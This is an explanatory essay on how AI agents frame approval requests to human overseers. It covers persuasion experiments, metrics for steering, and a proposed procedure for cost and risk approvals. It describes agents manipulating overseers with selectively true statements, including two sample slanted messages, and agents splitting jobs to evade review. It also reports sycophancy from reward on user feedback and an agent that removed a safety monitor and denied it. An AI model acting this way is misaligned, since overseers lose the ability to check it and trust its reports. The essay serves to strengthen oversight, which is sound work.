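In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy, including storytelling and moral appeals. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

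The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The conversations averaged nine minutes, which is too short for anyone to check 25 claims. Evidence was the most effective means of persuasion in this study, where the models could make any claim, but it was the safest kind of help in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where software guaranteed that quotations came word for word from web pages. An overseer therefore needs evidence she can trace to a source, and no more of it than she has time to check.

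*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured how persuasion affects accuracy. Participants earned money for correct answers on a two-option quiz, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human argued for an answer. The researchers decided at random whether that answer was right or wrong.

| Persuader | Followed it towards the right answer | Followed it towards the wrong answer |
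|---|---|---|
| Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Each quiz question had only two options, so anyone who didn't follow Claude towards the wrong answer chose the right one. When Claude misled people, they were right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Claude's influence weakened over the quiz as people discovered that it was unreliable. An overseer who never learns how her approvals turned out wouldn't be able to discover this.

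*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that persuasion had sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes.

AI persuasion seems to work much better when the issue is the subject of the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an assistant covertly tried for eight weeks to change people's views on a universal basic income, with little effect. A single open conversation about the policy moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale, which was ten times as much as the covert persuasion did. An engineer who asks an agent to justify its request is also having an open conversation about the issue.

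### Measures that separate information from steering

A good aid should change some verdicts. If an engineer is about to approve an update but refuses after learning that it doubles the failure rate, the aid has worked as intended. A changed verdict therefore doesn't prove that the aid steered the engineer. An aid could also steer people without changing the overall approval rate, by misleading some into approving and as many others into refusing.

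The simplest measure of influence is how far someone moves towards advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment that records people's forecasts before and after they see advice from an AI or a human expert. If an engineer first estimates $2,000, the AI suggests $10,000 and she changes her answer to $6,000, she has moved halfway. This measures how much she relied on the advice but not whether she was right to rely on it.

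When the right answer is known, researchers can look separately at cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, as Jain and colleagues did. Moving towards the AI's answer raises people's accuracy in the first set and lowers it in the second, while a better understanding of the question should raise it in both. This suggests a rough way to separate the two effects:

pull towards the AI = (change when it is right − change when it is wrong) / 2

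general improvement = (change when it is right + change when it is wrong) / 2

The table applies these formulas to the experiments on AI help, in percentage points.

| Help | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Pull towards the AI | General improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence (Jain and colleagues) | +8 | +3 | 3 | 5 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | +15 | −17 | 16 | −1 |
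| Two answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17 | +5 | 6 | 11 |
| Up to three answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7 | −16 | 12 | −4 |

Some of these changes could be due to chance, and the experiments used different questions and models, so small differences between rows mean little. But the two kinds of help that Jain and colleagues tested came from the same AI and concerned the same sentences. Evidence mostly made people better at the task, while verdicts mostly moved them towards the AI's answer.

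A large pull is a warning sign in oversight, because an overseer who simply adopts the agent's view adds no check on it. It isn't always a fault, though, since it makes sense to follow an adviser who is usually right.

Spiro used a regression to separate the same two influences in a forecasting community. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched, he estimated how far the crowd's forecast moved towards the eventual outcome and how far towards the models' forecasts. The crowd moved towards the outcome. Its movement towards the models was small enough that it could have been due to chance, but the study had only a 23% probability of detecting an effect of that size.

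Liu and colleagues' method gives clearer evidence of cause, because they chose at random which answer the persuader supported. An organisation could do something similar with past requests whose outcomes it knows, by having an agent argue for approval in some cases and refusal in others. If reviewers follow the agent about equally often whether it is right or wrong, they are responding to the agent rather than to the facts.

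None of these measures works for questions of value, which have no right answer. In trials of decision aids, researchers ask patients what matters to them and check whether their choices match what they said. Before seeing any request, an overseer could likewise state how much risk of an outage she would accept for a given saving, and the organisation could compare her later approvals with that statement. A match can be misleading if the aid also shapes what people say they value, which is a reason to ask them before they see the aid.

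An organisation could also measure how far an aid moves people from their typical unaided answer, as Bavli and Mozer did with comparable-case guidance for jurors.

Slovic and colleagues' mock trial suggests a different check, which is to let someone criticise the comparison and see whether the verdict changes. Adding the critique returned the share of guilty verdicts almost to its original level. The critique mostly disputed the conclusions drawn from the figures, not the figures themselves, so the earlier fall was probably due in large part to the suggestion that a small risk must be acceptable. However, the critique also came from a partisan, and may have swayed people just as the company's expert had.

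## How an AI system can put a question of scale to its overseer

Someone has to decide what the engineer sees before she clicks "approve" or "deny". Her organisation could show her only the request, or add comparisons chosen by a fixed rule. It could also ask only for her priorities and have software work out the amounts, or stop sending her routine requests. Each option has serious arguments in its favour and weaknesses that the others can partly offset.

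### The request on its own

The argument for adding nothing is that an overseer is useful only if she can disagree with the agent. If she reads its figures first, she will tend to repeat its mistakes. Suppose she and the agent each estimate a cost, and each is typically wrong by a factor of ten, which is an error variance of 1 on the log scale. If neither is biased and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging the logarithms of their estimates gives

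error variance of the average = (1 + *r*)/2

Suppose an overseer and an AI agent each estimate a quantity, each is typically off by a factor of 10, and the agent combines the two estimates by taking their geometric mean. If their errors are independent, the typical error falls to a factor of 5. If the overseer reads the agent's figure first, and this raises the correlation between their errors on a log scale (*r*) to 0.8, the typical error falls only to a factor of about 9. American courts keep other juries' awards from jurors for a similar reason.

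But this assumes that the overseer knows as much as the agent. Someone with no sense of scale might typically be wrong by a factor of 100, an error variance of 4. The average of the two estimates then has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the agent's estimate alone. Even with the best possible weights, including her estimate only reduces the typical error from a factor of 10 to about 8. Adding more overseers may not help much, because people who all guess that unfamiliar quantities are closer to familiar ones than they really are make the same mistake.

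An organisation can keep most of the benefit of independence by recording the overseer's answer before she sees any context. Even the bare request has some influence on her, since the agent chose to write "40 lines" and "1 in 20,000 per run".

### Whether any presentation is neutral

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who also worked on the mock-jury experiments, imagined a woman who runs school cafeterias. Children eat more of whatever food is easiest to see and reach, so every arrangement influences them, and she has to choose one. Thaler and Sunstein concluded that she should arrange the food to leave the children best off, as long as they can still take what they like. Approval forms pose the same problem, because some fact has to come first and every amount needs a unit.

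The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010, in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, that deliberate influence isn't justified just because some influence is unavoidable. They distinguished persuading people with facts and reasons from shaping their choices by exploiting flaws in how they decide. Although an agent has to choose some unit, it can avoid the one that gets the most approvals.

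Another criticism is that people who respond to wording aren't always making a mistake. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that a speaker's choice between two equivalent wordings often carries information. For example, people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full earlier. An engineer who reads that "99.995% of runs succeed" may reasonably infer that the agent considers this a good rate. That inference is unsound if training has taught the agent to use that wording regardless of the rate.

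The cafeteria argument shows that somebody has to choose how to present a request, but not that the agent making the request should choose, or that all presentations are equally bad. Thaler and Sunstein also proposed a limit, borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, that a government shouldn't use a nudge it would be unwilling to defend in public. "We show the most expensive past job first because people then approve more" would fail that test.

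### Comparisons that a fixed rule picks

If a rule picks the comparisons before anyone knows the request, the agent can't look for flattering ones. Every reviewer also sees the same kind of information, which makes requests easier to compare. Standard information has helped patients understand risks, and mock jurors gave huge awards much less often when they had guidance about earlier awards.

A rule can still fail when an agent starts doing something new, because no past job resembles it. Comparing only with jobs from the past year also makes steady growth look normal. If the cost of a typical job triples each year, an overseer who sees only last year's figure will see a threefold increase but not the ninefold increase over two years. Including one permanent reference fact from an earlier year would make the growth visible.

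An agent could also exploit the rule by splitting a $100,000 job into fifty requests for $2,000 each, since every request may look ordinary compared with last year's jobs. The form therefore needs to show a running total for the project as well as the cost of the current request.

### Asking only for priorities, limits and rankings

Mock jurors agreed much more closely on how severely to punish a company than on a sum of money, and people can often rank quantities that they can't estimate. So perhaps an overseer should never have to judge an amount. She would say which outages are worse than others, what she wants to protect and where the agent must stop, and software would calculate the rest from bills and logs. This also respects her role, because she still decides what matters.

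Someone who can't tell whether $2,304 is a lot for a GPU test can't tell whether $5,000 is a sensible limit either, because a limit is also an amount. A limit can also become a target, which seems to have happened when mock jurors learned of a cap and gave higher awards.

Rankings avoid this problem but don't show how much better one outcome is than another. An engineer may rank a payment outage as worse than a wasted afternoon without revealing whether she would give up one afternoon or a hundred to prevent it. Software can narrow this down by presenting her with choices between packages and showing her what her choices imply. Suppose the update would halve the current tool's 14.6 failures a year. Paying $2,304 for a test that leads to the update would prevent 7.3 failures in the first year, or one for every $316. If she would pay that much to prevent a failure, she can approve the test.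 If she approves it but says she would pay at most $50 per failure, she needs to reconsider either her choice or her stated price.

The calculation also hides errors. If the agent has underestimated a request's cost a hundredfold and the overseer sees only that the request is "within your limits", nothing on the screen would make her suspicious. She needs to be able to open the calculation and change what it counts.

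### Leaving routine decisions to software

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did, and it was as strict late in a session as at the start. On this evidence, asking a person to approve every command wastes their attention and protects very little.

Many users have also already stopped reviewing commands. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check at all. After the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if Claude can't make progress.

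But someone has to decide which requests are routine, and that also takes a sense of scale. Software can calculate how many files a command will delete or how often a risk will recur, but it can't decide how large a total deserves a person's time.

Automation could also weaken the overseer's judgment in the cases she still gets, because someone who sees only exceptional requests never learns what ordinary ones look like. The organisation could send her a random sample of routine requests, with their actual costs. This would preserve some of her experience and also test the software that sorts the requests.

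These considerations favour automating most small decisions and showing rule-based context for the large ones. The overseer should give a first answer before seeing the context, and any calculation should start from her own priorities. None of this works if the agent writes its requests to win approval, so it matters what developers tell their models about influencing people.

### What developers ask of their models

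Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model to behave. By default, Claude must not psychologically manipulate users "against their own interests", for instance through false urgency or dishonest persuasion, even if the business that deploys it says otherwise. That wording alone doesn't cover all manipulation. An agent that manipulates an engineer into approving a harmless test takes the decision away from her, but may not have acted against her interests. The constitution's honesty section covers much of what is left, because it also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis.

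Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to add unnecessary caveats or check in more than it needs to on simple tasks. An agent that attached a page of context to every command would go against that advice.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should still approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but a model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like the answer. An agent therefore shouldn't play down a bill because the engineer is obviously in a hurry. A developer could apparently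 still instruct an agent to argue for its own requests, so an organisation that wants balanced requests should say so.

The new Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what people really want. The Spec says a model should instead consider how someone might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and help her reflect. It shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Choosing between two true comparisons is one such difficult case.

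The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec addressed true but slanted statements. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the Spec barred models from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes a rule against lying "by omitting important context". These norms suit oversight well, but models don't always follow them. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

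### A procedure for large requests

The procedure below is a new proposal that combines methods from studies of juries, forecasts, reference facts and decision aids. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Separate fact from value.** The form asks what the job will cost and do, and then asks separately whether that is acceptable. The agent supplies facts and no recommendation, because people who saw an AI's verdict alongside its evidence often followed it into mistakes.
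2. **Take a first answer before giving context.** The overseer writes down her estimates and a provisional verdict, or ticks "I don't know". The form then hides her estimates, because students who could see theirs revised them less accurately.
3. **State each quantity with its range and source.** Software should calculate the range from past runs if it can, since agents' own 90% ranges for token use contained the true figure only about half the time.
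4. **Convert the quantity into a total she can use.** Policymakers responded more to a programme's impact when a calculator did the division for them. Ordinary code should do the arithmetic.
5. **Give reference facts on both sides of the figure.** Facts from both ends of the scale improved people's estimates of energy use, while facts from the high end alone left small appliances overestimated.
6. **Name the rule that chose the facts.** True populations that fitted students' mistaken beliefs made their rankings worse, and an overseer can't detect a selection like that from the facts themselves.
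7. **Take a second answer and the reason for it.** Comparing the two answers shows what the context changed, much as the comparable-case trial did by comparing groups. The reason helps a later reviewer see whether she used the facts or simply deferred to the agent.
8. **State what would change the AI's own figure.** NASA's managers kept an estimate of 1 in 100,000 while damaged seals were coming back from flights. It is harder to ignore evidence that contradicts an estimate if the estimate came with a condition for revising it.

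Experiments directly support using the totals and the two-sided reference facts, though the participants were not overseeing AI. The case for naming the rule, asking for a reason and stating what would change the figure rests mostly on inference.

### A request that steers with true statements

The engineer's request leaves out a good deal. It asks for approval of a 12-hour test, but the failure rate matters mainly if the update goes live afterwards. Suppose that it will, without a further approval. Suppose also that the agent sends this message instead of the original:

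> The update halves the tool's failure rate, and 99.995% of runs succeed. It changes only 40 lines. The test takes 12 hours and costs about a fifth as much as one we ran in June. No change to this library has caused an outage since March.

Every sentence in this example is true, but the message gives no total cost, and the June test was unusually expensive. The message reports success per run but not how often the tool runs, and it mentions the 40 lines but not the services that depend on them. Its history of the library starts just after an outage.

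The agent could push her the other way with equally true statements:

> The updated tool could fail 21 times a year. The test costs three times as much as a typical one. The update edits a library that 1,200 services use, and a change to that library caused an outage in March.

If one message would lead her to approve and the other to refuse, then the choice of message has decided the matter.

### The same request, repaired

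The form starts with the engineer's own estimates. She guesses that the test will cost $20,000 and that the tool will fail less than once a year. She leans towards refusing because of the cost.

The form then shows her the table below. All the figures that weren't in the original request are invented. Software ranked last year's comparable cases by size, and the last column gives the cases at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

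| Quantity | Figure | Range | Source | Comparable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | $2,304 | $1,536 to $3,072 | 768 GPU-hours at an assumed $3 an hour, with a range of $2 to $4 | Tests: $90, $700, $11,000 |
| Failures of the tool in a year | 7 | 1.5 to 21 | 3 failures in 60,000 trial runs, and 146,000 runs a year | Other tools: 2, 12, 60 |
| Services that call the changed code | 310 | 310 to 420 | Code search, with 110 unclear cases | Earlier changes: 4, 90, 800 |
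| Outages per 1,000 changes of this kind | 10 | 1 to 36 | 2 outages after the last 200 changes to the library | Other libraries: 2, 7, 50 |

The range for failures is wide because three failures are little evidence. If the trial runs were independent and resembled normal use, a standard 95% confidence interval for the expected number of failures in 60,000 runs is about 0.6 to 8.8. Scaled to 146,000 runs a year, that is about 1.5 to 21 failures a year.

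The last row covers the risk that the edited library could break other services, which the original request didn't quantify. The 1 in 20,000 chance concerns only the tool itself. The agent has no model of the risk to other services, so the form uses the library's history.

Below the table, the form defines a failure as a stopped run that someone has to restart, which usually takes 20 minutes. It also describes the alternatives in the same units. Keeping the current tool costs nothing now and means about 15 failures a year. A test on 8 GPUs would cost $288 but cover an eighth as many cases.

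Finally, the form states what would lead the agent to revise its figures, such as three failures in the first 10,000 live runs, which take 25 days. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of seeing three or more failures in those runs would be only about 1.4%.

The engineer now approves the test, provided that payment services keep the old library until the tool has completed 10,000 runs. She writes that the test is much cheaper than she had thought, but that a 1% chance of a payment outage is too high. The context corrected the mistake about cost behind her first objection. Her objection to the outage risk rests on her own priorities, and the form included no guidance on how much a payment outage should matter.

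### Testing for steering

A well-meant form can still push people towards a verdict, and its designers may not notice. Four tests would help an organisation find out.

The organisation can test whether format affects approvals by randomly giving some reviewers the failure rate and others the success rate, or some a cost per hour and others a total. The facts are equivalent, so a difference in approval rates comes from the presentation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 70% and 60%, the organisation would need about 350 independent decisions under each format. A small team might have to use past requests to collect that many.

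A difference in approval rates doesn't show which format is better. People may approve less often when they see failures per year because that format helps them understand the risk. To decide, the organisation can ask both groups to estimate something with a known answer, such as how many failures the tool had last year.

The organisation can randomise the reference facts by drawing several sets of past cases by the same rule and showing each reviewer one set. All the sets describe the same population, so a reviewer has no good reason to change her verdict based on which set she saw. Suppose reviewers name the most they would pay to prevent an outage. One group sees past payments that average $500, and another sees an average of $2,000. If the second group's limits are typically twice as high, the elasticity of the limits to the facts is log 2/log 4, or 0.5. An elasticity near 0 would mean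 that the draw hardly matters, and one near 1 would mean that reviewers mostly copy what they see.

**A second AI system can choose comparisons from the same records**, provided it has nothing to gain from approval. If reviewers approve 80% of requests with the agent's comparisons and 60% with the second system's, the agent's choices deserve a close look. Agreement between the systems is weaker evidence that the agent's choices are sound, because models from different companies often make similar errors. The organisation could also draw a set of facts at random, to get a comparison that doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

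**An AI system should compare the drop in noise with the shift in the average.** Good context should bring reviewers' answers closer together without shifting them all for no reason. Suppose that without context, reviewers name limits whose base-10 logarithms have an average of 3 ($1,000) and a noise variance of 0.64. The table shows two hypothetical ways of giving them context.

| | Typical limit | Noise variance | Squared shift from $1,000 | Sum |
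|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | $1,000 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Context A | $1,260 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Context B | $7,940 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Both kinds of context reduce the noise by the same amount, so an organisation that measured only agreement would think them equally good. But Context B also moves the typical limit almost eightfold. That doesn't prove steering, since the unaided limit may have been far too low, perhaps because reviewers hadn't realised what an outage does to customers. The organisation should find out which fact caused the shift and whether the shift remains when that fact is replaced with other true ones. For questions of fact, it can instead measure log errors against the right answer.

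### If the AI's figures are wrong

The procedure makes an accurate AI more useful, but it also increases the danger from an inaccurate one, because a range and a source make a false figure more convincing.

The overseer's first answer offers some protection, since the form can flag any large gap between her estimate and the AI's, but it is hard to choose the threshold. Suppose her estimates are unbiased but typically wrong by a factor of about 30. If the form flags every gap larger than a factor of 10, it will flag about half of all requests even when the AI is exactly right. If it flags only gaps larger than a factor of 1,000, it will raise false alarms on about 5% of requests, but it will miss three-quarters of the cases in which the AI's figure is 100 times too low.

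Turning the estimate into a binding limit is often better. If the agent puts the cost between $1,536 and $3,072, software outside the agent's control can stop the test when the bill reaches $3,072, so the worst result is an unfinished test. Software could also restore the old tool after three failures in the first 10,000 runs. Such limits don't work for harm that happens all at once, such as deleting data that has no backup. Those requests need an independent check of the figures before anyone approves them.

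### If the AI gains from approval

If a developer rewards an agent for completing tasks, the agent could become manipulative without anyone intending it, because it can't complete a task that the overseer refuses. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, even though the Model Spec prohibited such behaviour, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out. OpenAI linked the problem partly to changes meant to make better use of user feedback. Training on overseers' clicks could have a similar effect on approval requests.

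The agent's account of its own actions may be unreliable too. OpenAI had recently disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The facts on the form should therefore come from billing records, logs and code searches that the agent can't edit, and someone other than the agent should maintain the rule that picks comparisons.

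Developers could also leave approvals out of the reward and score the agent's figures against what later happens. This wouldn't remove every incentive to mislead, because an agent can forecast every bill perfectly and still not mention a cheaper option. A second system could help here. Its only task would be to look for a smaller or safer way to get the same result and add it to the form.

### If the context costs more than the decision merits

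Suppose the full procedure takes three minutes of an engineer's time, at $100 an hour. Each use costs $5. If it prevents a bad decision in 1 case out of 50, it pays for itself only when a bad decision costs more than

$5 / 0.02 = $250

A $2,304 test that leads to a change in shared code easily justifies filling in the eight steps, but a command that deletes one temporary file doesn't. Someone who had to fill them in for commands like that would soon start clicking through without thinking, so an automated check is better there.

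The organisation should apply the threshold to the whole class of similar requests. An agent that runs a $2 job 400 times a day will spend $292,000 a year, though each run looks trivial. An overseer would need three minutes to make one careful decision about the class and limit how often the agent may run the job, but 20 hours a day to review each run.
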